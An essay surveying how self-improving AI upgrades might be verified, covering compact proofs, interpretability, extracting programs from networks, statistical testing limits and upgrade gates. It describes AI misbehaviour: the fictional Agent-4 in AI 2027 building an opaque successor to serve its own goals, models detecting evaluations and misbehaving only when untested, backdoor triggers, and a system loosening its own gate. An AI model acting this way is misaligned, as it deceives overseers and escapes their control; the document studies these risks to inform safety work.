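Suppose the list has four numbers between 0 and 63. The most direct way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64<sup>4</sup> lists, about 16.8 million. But the network may work by attending most to the largest number and copying it. If so, a proof could check that each number gets more attention than each smaller one, which takes 2,016 comparisons, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. The proof must also establish a limit on how much the rest of the network could disturb the result.

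The shorter proof usually guarantees less. It might establish that the network is right at least 80 per cent of the time when running the network on every list would show 99 per cent. The guarantee is weaker if the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, so Gross and colleagues suggest grading an explanation by the strength of the guarantee it produces. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case limit on performance. The limit holds even if the explanation is false, though it may then be too weak to be useful.

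The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". A trained network never follows a simple explanation exactly, and the small deviations have no pattern that a proof could exploit. A worst-case proof has to assume they all add up in the same direction. For example, 10,000 independent deviations of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 1, but a worst-case proof must allow for a total of 100. With a hundred times as many deviations, the typical total grows tenfold and the worst case grows a hundredfold.

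### Whether newer models are easier to read

Compact proofs also depend on somebody finding an explanation of how the network works. Single neurons in a language model are hard to label because they often respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network that imitates part of the model using features that are easier to label, such as "growing a pathogen". The second network can be a sparse autoencoder, which reproduces the numbers passing through a layer, or a transcoder, which reproduces one of the layer's calculations.

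Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these readings are. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. Their score divides the number of features on both lists by the number on either list, so if 15 of the 20 stay, the score is 15/25, or 0.6. The averages across layers were:

| Model | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
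|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | – |

GPT-2 is by far the oldest of these models, and it has the lowest score in one column and the highest in the other. The scores show no trend toward newer models being easier or harder to read. All five models are also tiny by the standards of 2026, and their replacement networks were designed differently.

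A change in the features may reflect a real change in the model, since GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word after 21 per cent of the synonym replacements. But the labels can mislead an auditor. In Ladner and Althoff's example, a rewording changed the main features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, without changing the request's meaning.

Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier to prove an upper limit on how far a replacement network can differ from the part of GPT-2 it imitates. Retraining one replacement network with verification in mind lowered that limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 main features that the feature would survive a rewording. They treated each layer separately because the verifiers could not yet handle a full model.

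### Estimates as a substitute for proof

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, proposes giving an algorithm an explanation of a neural network, which the algorithm would use to estimate how the network behaves on average. ARC wants a method that needs neither a worst-case proof nor a person to interpret the network. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

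Such an estimate assumes that deviations with no known pattern roughly cancel out. Suppose a neuron adds up many small, unrelated influences, so that its total follows a bell curve. The chance that the total exceeds its average by more than five standard deviations is about one in 3.5 million. An algorithm can calculate this from the average and standard deviation, while observing it even once by running the network on random inputs would take millions of runs. But if the influences are correlated in an unknown way, the calculation can be badly wrong.

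ARC conjectures that an algorithm using a network's structure can always estimate its behaviour at least as well as random sampling can with the same amount of computation. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives some support for this. With about as much computation as N test runs, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30 per cent. But these were untrained networks with random weights. ARC's Jacob Hilton says in the talk *Low probability estimation* that the team turned to such networks after earlier work on estimating rare events.

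*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's eventual plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably low. ARC's executive director calls the research "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. The plan still has to specify formally what counts as a catastrophe. Training against an estimate also rewards a model for making the estimate wrong, so the plan requires an estimator that stays accurate under such training. A planner that passed this check would have a low estimated rate of catastrophe, but no proof that the true rate is low.

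## Whether an AI would rebuild itself in a form it can verify

Verifying a network or estimating its behaviour means taking its weights as given. An AI that could redesign itself might replace the weights with ordinary code and then prove properties of that code. The new planner would be a program made of functions, each with its own specification, and the methods that worked for seL4 and xv6 would apply to it.

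### Where the proposal comes from

Omohundro's early work offers a motive for an AI to rebuild itself. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on one architecture, one he derived from von Neumann's work on economics. In 2008 he added that such systems will be driven to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions. These claims concern what a system wants and how it chooses, not whether it would turn learned weights into code.

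Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful AI run only as proof-carrying code. They expect that this code "will generally not be neural networks", because the insides of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would still discover knowledge and algorithms, which AI would then turn into code with proofs. People would keep control of the specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro propose this as a rule for people to impose on AI, and they don't predict what an AI would choose for itself.

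In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario written as a forecast, an AI called Agent-4 does choose to rebuild itself in a more readable form. In November 2027 it comes to understand its own circuits, untangles them and builds a successor, Agent-5, which is partly a neural network and partly a conventional program. Much of what used to be weights is now code that an AI can read, but the code is "very long and arcane" and may be as opaque to people as the weights were. Agent-4 doesn't prove anything about this code. It wants a smarter successor that will serve its own goals, and it favours this line of research partly because people will find it hard to follow.

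The idea that an AI would choose to become provable code therefore combines parts of all three accounts. Whether the AI could succeed depends on how well the possible methods work.

### Extracting a program from a trained network

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automatically extracted Python programs from small networks. Each network read one or two lists of numbers, one position at a time, and kept a short memory of what it had read. The researchers searched for the smallest network that made no mistakes in testing, then simplified its weights. If its memory took only certain distinct values, the researchers replaced those values with bits or whole numbers and looked for the shortest formulas that updated them.

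One network had learned to add binary numbers. Its memory formed four clusters, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the carry. The program extracted from the network carries a 1 whenever at least two of the three bits it is adding are 1. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. This is a small example of the whole proposal, since a network found the method and a proof shows that it works for every input.

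The networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, as far as testing could show, but the extraction worked on only 32. It failed on tasks such as finding the largest number so far and checking whether brackets balance. Some of the networks it failed on stored information in continuously varying numbers, which the method couldn't convert. All the networks were tiny, and none needed a memory of more than 81 numbers.

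A correct program can still be hard to read. One network had learned to add the last five numbers in a list. Without the step that simplifies the weights, the extracted program started from the values 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and updated them by formulas such as b − e + 8. With that step, the program stored five numbers and added them.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small transformers into programs in a version of RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute. They then removed the lines that made little difference to the output. The full translation had 56 lines for a one-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network that does the same job. It grows this quickly because it follows every path through the network, and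 each layer multiplies the number of paths. In both cases, only three lines remained after pruning, which count the characters and favour the most common one.

The full translation is exact if a simpler operation can replace one of the network's rescaling steps, but the short program is only approximate. Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network's answers on at least 90 per cent of inputs. By that standard they succeeded on eight of 11 algorithmic tasks and on nine of 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules. They failed with every network that could not handle strings longer than those it had trained on. Such networks may rely on complicated shortcuts that no short program can reproduce, so the least reliable parts of an AI might also be the hardest for it to convert.

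Language models can now do some of this work by reading the weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied a network of 20,486 weights that plays the computer game Breakout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written the weights directly, without training. Two AI models independently turned the network back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

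That network was unusually easy to read, because Astra had planned a strategy and encoded it in about 4 per cent of the weights. Goworek and colleagues also trained networks in the normal way on three new games. Astra could tell from their weights where things were on the board, but it mostly missed how the games worked. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to reach the mole and then choose the "do nothing" action.

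### Training a network to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained networks to be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling finished ones. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

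The networks learned to predict Python code. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One network does this with a circuit of nine connections, in which one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the text. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger share than in ordinary networks. *Weights to Code* (2026) describes the Discrete Transformer, another design made to be readable, from which researchers can extract programs.

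Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as ordinary networks of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think better methods could reduce this gap, but they think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny fraction of what even GPT-3 has. But making a network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both its ability and its readability.

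Understanding a circuit is also much less than proving something about it. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits and tested their explanations by experiment rather than proving them. To make the method more practical, they tried training a sparse network to imitate an ordinary one. Changing the sparse network's record of the quotation mark also changed the ordinary network's prediction, but they describe these results as preliminary.

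### Writing the program directly

An AI may not need to decode its weights if it can write down what it knows. People do this when they turn their sense of how objects fall into equations. Goworek and colleagues tested several models by asking each for a Breakout strategy, once as a Python program and once as network weights:

| Model | Score of its program | Score of its network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 580 | About 31 |
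| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 439 | 19 to 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 129 | Below 5 |

Every model's programs scored higher than its networks. The samples were small and came from a three-day project, but readable code was clearly the better form for a game with simple rules.

Recognising handwritten digits is different, because nobody knows a short list of rules for it. Astra wrote networks for this too, with detectors for strokes, loops and bars, but without seeing any of the images. These networks were right 50 per cent of the time on average. A network of the same size trained on the images reached 97 per cent, and comparing each image with the average picture of each digit reached 82 per cent. Astra might have done better with access to the images, or by writing Python. Still, it could evidently put only part of its knowledge of digits into explicit form.

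AI agents have already written much larger programs with proofs, such as Philipp's security software, but the skill to write them stayed in the agents' weights. An AI could move many of its routine tasks into verified programs and still depend on an unverified network to choose which program to use and to write new ones.

To get rid of that network too, the AI would have to design a complete replacement from scratch. Nobody has built a general AI of this kind. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a complete design, but its initial search for proofs would take far too long. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove an AI would keep to its goals, except with a fictitious design that needs "infeasibly much computational resources". His doubt is an intuition with no theorem behind it, though no working system contradicts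 it.

### Whether readable code would perform as well

Tegmark and Omohundro admit that learned systems such as translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code. They attribute this to how neural networks learn. Training can adjust billions of weights a little at a time by calculating which small changes will help. Nobody can search through Python programs that way. But once training has found a good algorithm, they argue, converting it to conventional software should not reduce its performance.

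The argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. A trained network is already an algorithm that conventional software can run by multiplying matrices, but that program is no easier to verify than the weights. Converting the network into another program is useful only if some program is both as good as the network and much easier to understand. Three lines of code were enough to find the most frequent character, but Gao and colleagues warn that more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

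*AI 2027* goes further and expects readable code to make an AI more capable. Training improves a network in small steps, so it can get stuck where every small change makes the network worse. An engineer who understands the design can make a large change instead. Language models often learn many special-purpose tricks where one general method would do. For example, they are worse at arithmetic than a pocket calculator, and an AI that understood its own circuits could build a perfect calculator into itself.

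The Breakout results seemed to support this. In the original MIT experiment, Astra's hand-written network scored 517, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million training steps. But Goworek and colleagues point out that other researchers reached about 679 with better-tuned training, though those researchers may have calculated scores differently. The trained network's low score in the MIT experiment may therefore be mostly due to poor training.

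The effect on speed is also mixed. A program that does arithmetic or follows a ball needs far less computation than a network doing the same job, but sparse networks need far more than ordinary ones. An AI therefore has a good reason to convert skills like arithmetic into programs, but making the rest of itself readable would take far more computation.

There may also be skills that no short program can perform. Legg proved that the most general predictors must be complex, although his standard of generality is extreme. Huang and colleagues think that a language model's training data are probably too varied for the whole model to reduce to a simple program, but that it may contain simple programs for particular tasks.

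Length alone need not prevent verification. A checker can examine each entry in a database of a million facts separately, so the effort grows in proportion to the number of entries. The effort grows faster when the parts depend on one another, as the invariants and operations in seL4 do. An AI that turned its weights into a million interdependent rules could read each rule but could not establish what they do together.

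### Showing that the new version matches the old

If a specification exists, the converted program has to satisfy it but doesn't have to match the network. Michaud and colleagues proved that their program adds numbers correctly, and the proof doesn't depend on what the network did. For skills such as judging whether a plan is sensible, the only standard available may be that the new version behaves like the old one. Proving this requires proving something about the network for every input, which the conversion was supposed to avoid.

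Testing whether a replacement part matches the original is easier, but small differences can add up. Suppose an AI replaces ten of its parts with programs that each agree with the original part on 90 per cent of inputs. If the disagreements are independent and any one of them changes the final answer, the new system agrees with the old one only about 35 per cent of the time. If each part agrees on 99 per cent of inputs, the whole system still agrees only about 90 per cent of the time.

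A rebuilt AI that perfectly matches the old version also keeps its faults. When AI models translated some poorly written Breakout networks into Python, the programs reproduced every bad move. But faults are easier to find in a form that somebody understands. Gao and colleagues worked out that one of their networks judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging over all the text so far. They correctly predicted that a very long list would therefore confuse it. Very long lists also confused ordinary networks of similar ability. An AI that understood itself this well could repair such a fault and recheck only the parts affected by the repair, which would make each later upgrade safer.

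### Competition

Rebuilding takes time, and competitors may use that time to get ahead. In *AI 2027*, the safety team at the company that built Agent-4 asks to stop using it and build a transparent system, even a less capable one. The company's leaders are interested, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and the company keeps using Agent-4. By then its AIs make a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week, so in a one-month delay the company would lose about four years of progress at the normal rate.

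In the story, the company rejects a transparent system that would be weaker, then accepts Agent-5, which is partly readable and much stronger. The story is invented, so it isn't evidence of how a real company would act, but it illustrates how much depends on whether making a system readable makes it less capable. If readable designs really need 100 times as much computation, competition will discourage companies from using them.

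Tegmark and Omohundro want to remove this pressure with a worldwide standard under which powerful computer chips run only code that carries a proof. Competitors would then face the same burden. The standard would need tamper-proof chips and agreement between governments and companies.

### Wanting to rebuild and being able to

Omohundro's argument gives an AI a reason to want a form it can verify. A system that cares about its goals needs to know that its successor will share them. Salib objected that an AI can't easily read its own goals from its weights, and readable code would make this easier. But the argument depends on the AI having stable goals and planning for the long term. An AI trained mainly to finish tasks might prefer whatever upgrade raised its score soonest and be satisfied with a successor that passed its tests.

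An AI would also need the ability to rebuild itself this way. Tegmark and Omohundro suspect that converting all of one's own knowledge into code takes at least human-level general intelligence, since humans are the only species that does it fairly well. They worry that the method might therefore become available only after people have built the kind of AI it was meant to make safe. As an alternative, they suggest having another AI study the network from outside. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 is not capable enough to work out a network's mechanisms from its parts. Agent-4 succeeds with 300,000 copies working far faster than people, by starting with tiny networks and gradually scaling up the methods that work.

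By 2026, models had taken early steps toward understanding networks from their weights. When Goworek and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, the weights of game-playing networks, it mostly guessed which game each one played, giving the same answer for 19 of 20. Opus 5, released in July 2026, identified 28 of 29 correctly. The networks were small, and naming a game requires much less than explaining how a network plays it.

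Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of two small language models, 190 million for each, and asked it which model had been tampered with. They had trained one of the two to produce gibberish after a secret trigger word. Astra could read the files but not run code. It picked the right model in all ten attempts when the tampering had taken place throughout training, and in seven of ten, which could be luck, when the tampering had come afterwards. It never found the trigger or worked out what the tampering did. It might have done better with programming tools, but it was still far from being able to turn even a small language model into a program, let alone a model of its own size.

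A more capable AI would find it easier to read a network of a given size, but its own network might also be larger or more intricate. Nobody has measured whether the ability to read networks grows faster than their complexity. An AI that couldn't convert all of itself into a verifiable form could still rebuild the parts that follow clear rules. For example, a planner might use verified code to search for routes and a network to judge whether a road is safe to cross. A proof could then show that the search never misses a shorter route on the map it receives, but the plan would still depend on the network's unverified judgement.

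## Why tests miss rare failures

When nobody can prove that a planner's judgement is sound, a gate has to rely on tests. A few thousand tests can show that failures are uncommon, but it takes far more to show that they are extremely rare. Even extremely rare failures matter, because they can happen regularly when an AI runs as thousands of copies.

### The rule of three

Suppose a planner fails on a fraction p of problems, and the gate gives it N problems picked independently and at random. The chance that it solves them all is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. If it does solve them all, the gate can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would have made this outcome less than 5 per cent likely. The borderline rate satisfies

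(1 − p)<sup>N</sup> = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e<sup>−pN</sup>, and e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05. So pN is about 3, and the failure rate is below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

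Ten thousand copies of the planner could finish three billion such tests in three and a half days, so the last row is feasible for short tasks that a computer can mark. But even at one cent per test, it would cost $30 million for each upgrade. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/N. If somebody then repairs the fault, the count has to start again, because the repair may have added a new fault.

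### Software that must almost never fail

Butler and Finelli (1993) described this limit for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers.

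Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a program runs without failing. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should give the program only a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. For the same chance of lasting another billion hours, the program must first run for a billion hours without failing.

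Debugging also brings diminishing gains, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1984 study by E. N. Adams of IBM, who found that about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A test would almost certainly miss any given one. But a thousand such faults would together cause an error every five years, and across 10,000 machines running the software, an error would occur every four or five hours.

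Engineers hoped to get around the limit by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. As with independent proof checkers, this works well only if the versions' errors are unrelated. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly.

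Testing cannot establish that very reliable versions of a program fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would underestimate the risk several hundredfold. The same problem arises when several AI models vote on whether to approve an upgrade.

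*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Guidelines in Britain's nuclear industry told engineers never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, and to add separate safety mechanisms instead.

### How risk adds up over many upgrades

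Small risks add up over many upgrades. If each upgrade has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad upgrade in a thousand is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent. To keep it below 1 per cent, the risk for each upgrade must be about one in 100,000. Showing this by counting would take 300,000 upgrades without a bad one, which is 300 times as many as the gate is supposed to check.

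A record of success builds confidence slowly. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no prior opinion who has seen a method succeed n times out of n should put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 good upgrades, that is about 95 per cent. Engineers in other fields build trust by making small changes and leaving each one in use long enough to show whether it is reliable. A system that upgrades itself every day leaves no time for this. Littlewood and Strigini also report that some large software systems reached a point where the next repair was as likely to make them worse as better.

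If every upgrade carries the same risk, a system that never stops upgrading will eventually install a bad version. The total risk stays bounded only if the risk per upgrade keeps falling fast enough. For example, if the nth upgrade has a risk of 1/n<sup>2</sup> per cent, the risks add up to about 1.6 per cent over endless upgrades. But the thousandth upgrade must then have a risk of only one in 100 million.

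### Why an AI upgrade is harder to test

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the planner behaves the same way in tests as in real use. All three are doubtful for an AI.

A developer might generate a million test problems by filling in 1,000 templates with different names and numbers. If the planner solves either all or none of the problems from each template, the million tests provide only as much evidence as 1,000 tests. If it passes them all, the rule of three means its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, rather than the three in a million that a million independent tests would imply.

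Tests also have to contain each kind of problem as often as it occurs in real use. Suppose a planner fails only when a bridge is closed, which happens in one test in a million but in one real journey in a thousand. Its failure rate in use is then a thousand times higher than in testing. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody knew how to carry a reliability figure over from one environment to another.

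A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could tell a random test from a random real case 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

Suppose a planner misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and it fails to recognise only one test in 100. Then 300,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 3,000 that it didn't recognise, and the limit on the failure rate after N clean tests is 300/N instead of 3/N. If the planner recognises every test, clean results put no limit on how often it misbehaves in use. More capable models will probably recognise more tests, so ruling out this kind of failure is likely to get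 harder with each upgrade unless the tests become more realistic just as fast.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Counting failures records only whether the planner failed each test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measures how close the model came to failing. For each query, it estimates the elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so researchers can calculate that a particular harmful answer has a one-in-a-trillion chance without waiting for it to appear.

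They then study how the highest elicitation probability rises as they try more queries. An invented example shows the idea:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| 100 | 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10<sup>−2</sup> |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10<sup>−1</sup> |

The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries. A developer who tried 1,000 queries would probably never see the behaviour, but could forecast about a one in ten chance that at least one of 100,000 queries would produce it. Jones and colleagues found they could forecast dangerous behaviours this way, including help with chemical synthesis, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

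Extrapolating from observed failures works much less well. Butler and Finelli examined six programs whose failure rates had fallen steadily as programmers removed bugs. Even if the trend continued exactly, finding the last bug they needed to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The Anthropic method avoids this wait, but it assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. It could miss a fault triggered only by a secret phrase unlike anything in the test. A more capable tester could help by writing more realistic queries, but the forecast would still depend on the trend continuing.

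### Searching where failures are likely

Another method, importance sampling, makes failures more common in testing and then corrects the estimate to match real use. Suppose a planner fails only when all 30 doors on a route are locked, and each door is locked half the time, independently of the others. The failure rate is 1/2<sup>30</sup>, or about one in a billion. If the tester instead locks each simulated door 90 per cent of the time, the planner fails in about 4 per cent of tests. The tester then multiplies the measured failure rate by (0.5/0.9)<sup>30</sup>, the ratio of the real probability of failure to the simulated one. A thousand tests are enough to estimate the true rate to within about 15 per cent.

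Importance sampling requires the tester to know that locked doors are the danger. If the planner also fails for a reason the tester has not thought of, the estimate may leave those failures out. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested importance sampling on small transformers by searching for inputs that produced a chosen rare output. It gave better estimates than extrapolating from the network's internal numbers, and both methods did better than ordinary sampling. A more capable tester should be able to guess more of the ways a system can fail, so importance sampling should improve with each upgrade.

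Adversarial search looks for any input that causes a failure, without estimating how often failures occur. The overflow in Lean's runtime occurs only for the 24 largest 64-bit numbers, so random 64-bit numbers would trigger it about once in 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> attempts, but a tester who deliberately tries extreme values finds it at once. This method probably gains the most from a more capable tester. But when the search finds nothing, the rule of three does not apply, because the tester did not pick the inputs at random. The system may be safe, or the tester may not have been clever enough. If the system has also become better at hiding its faults, a better tester may be no more likely to find them.

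Fast simulation allows more tests in the same time. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to observe a failure at their one-in-a-billion standard if each test took a tenth of a second:

| Decisions in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A planner that makes only one important decision a day can still be hard to test. Butler and Finelli warn that programs that decide less often usually take longer over each decision, and that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. The simulation also has to be accurate enough to include the rare events that cause failures. A faster AI can run more simulations, but if upgrades also make it take ten times as many decisions a day, the simulator must run ten times faster just to keep up.

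### Finite risk and endless upgrades

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether a gate could accept safe changes forever while the total risk stays finite. His main assumption is that whatever the gate measures, some unsafe changes look just like safe ones. A stricter gate then lets through fewer unsafe changes but also rejects more safe ones.

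In his main example, the gate gives each change a score. The scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of the same width, and the safe average is one standard deviation higher. To accept only one unsafe change in a million, the gate needs a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. That is 3.75 standard deviations above the safe average, and only about one safe change in 11,500 scores that high.

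Suppose the gate's chances of accepting an unsafe change may add up to at most 1 over all its decisions. The best it can do is to spread this allowance evenly:

| Decisions | Share of unsafe changes accepted | Share of safe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted if all are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.33% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.0087% | 87 |

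Scrivens compares the 87 with about 500,000 for a proof-based gate that accepts half of the safe changes. He also proves, more generally, that if the permitted error at step n falls at least as fast as 1/n<sup>p</sup> for some p above 1, and the overlap is not too slight, the expected number of accepted safe changes stays finite however long the system runs. If the permitted error falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln<sup>2</sup> n), the total risk is still finite, but the gate may be able to accept safe changes forever, though very rarely.

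These figures depend heavily on how well the gate separates safe from unsafe changes. With averages five standard deviations apart, the same calculation allows about 600,000 acceptances in a million decisions, more than the proof-based gate. Scrivens reports separations of less than 0.1 in three physical systems, which would allow only one or two acceptances. His theorem rules out endless progress only for a gate whose ability to separate the two kinds of change stays below some limit, and the optimists expect testers to keep getting better at it.

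A sound proof-based gate is not limited by the bound because it never accepts an unsafe change, so its risk stays at zero however many safe changes it accepts. Scrivens builds one for a robot controller. Suppose the current controller keeps the robot at least a distance m from every obstacle in a fixed set of situations, and changing its parameters by an amount x moves the robot's path by at most Lx. Any change smaller than m/L is then safe in those situations. This gate also only accepts or rejects changes, but safe and unsafe changes do not overlap on what it measures, since no unsafe change is that small.

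The drawback is that the gate accepts only versions close to one somebody has already verified. Scrivens estimates that for a language model with 7 billion weights, the safe region has room for about two steps of training. The gate could accept tiny changes forever without the system getting far from where it started, and it checks only whether they are safe, not whether they improve anything. The system can go further only if somebody verifies a new starting point.

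The value of L can also be uncertain. For GPT-2, Scrivens estimated it by sampling and multiplied the result by five for safety. He then tested 50 changes inside the region and counted each as safe if it didn't double the model's measure of prediction error. All 50 were safe, but by the rule of three, those tests alone show only that fewer than 6 per cent of such changes are unsafe, so the claim of zero risk depends on the estimate of L.

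### Choosing upgrades on limited evidence

Tests also become less informative when a system uses them to choose among many candidates. Suppose the system creates 1,024 planners that answer yes-or-no questions by guessing, and tests each on the same ten questions. The chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 63 per cent. A gate that selected the planner with the highest score would then choose one that would be right only half the time on new questions.

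Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, work out when selection of this kind still leads to good performance on new data. They use a standard measure called capacity, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For instance, polynomials of degree d can take any pattern of positive and negative values at d + 1 points. A system that keeps raising the degree to fit its data better can eventually fit any set of examples, including random ones.

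Their main theorem concerns all the predictors that a system could reach by modifying itself. Learning from a limited number of examples is guaranteed to work for every possible source of data if and only if this whole collection has finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough, because an endless series of versions could include every predictor even if each version contained just one.

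Wang and colleagues propose a gate that accepts a new version of a system only if it meets two conditions. The new version must beat the old one on separate test data by more than the possible sampling error plus a fixed margin, and it must belong to a collection whose capacity was capped before anyone looked at the test data. With high probability, every accepted upgrade then reduces the true error by at least the margin. If the system starts with an error of 20 per cent, the best predictor in the collection has an error of 5 per cent, and the margin is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 15 upgrades.

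Further progress requires a higher cap or a smaller margin, and both take more test data. Ignoring constant factors, the sampling error is about the square root of the ratio of capacity to test examples. A capacity of 1,000 and a sampling error of 1 per cent therefore require about 10 million examples, and doubling the capacity doubles that number. If capacity grew in proportion to a system's size, the number of examples needed would too, so the exponent k in the yardstick would be 1 for this kind of testing.

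The guarantee assumes that the data are independent and come from one unchanging source, which is unlikely for a system that keeps taking on new work. The theorem does not show that a system without a cap will fail. Large neural networks often do much better on new data than worst-case theory predicts, and Wang and colleagues claim only that nobody can guarantee such results for every source of data. The error they bound is an average, so the gate would accept an upgrade that lowered it by a percentage point but added a disaster that happens once in a billion plans.

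The two conditions protect the system only while the gate stays in place. A system that gains from fitting its tests has an incentive to loosen the cap, so Wang and colleagues require that the system either cannot change its gate or can change it only in ways that preserve the cap. Checking those changes raises Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers again, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved it.

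## Whether models judge their own work better as they grow

If a gate can neither prove that a new version works nor run enough tests, it has to rely on review, in which the system reads its own plans, code or arguments and judges whether they are right. Optimists expect this judgement to improve with every upgrade. But upgrades also change the work being judged, and a better planner may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

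### The generation-verification gap

Suppose a model answers a problem many times, judges each answer and keeps only those it accepts. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, write it as

gap(f) = J(f[w]) − J(f).

J(f) is the average score of model f's answers, and f[w] is the same model after its own judgements, w, have filtered them.

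For example, a planner proposes 100 plans, of which 60 are sound. When it reviews them, it accepts 90 per cent of the sound plans and 30 per cent of the faulty ones. It keeps 54 sound plans and 12 faulty ones, so 82 per cent of those are sound. The gap between 60 and 82 per cent is 22 percentage points. If it accepted sound and faulty plans equally often, the gap would be zero.

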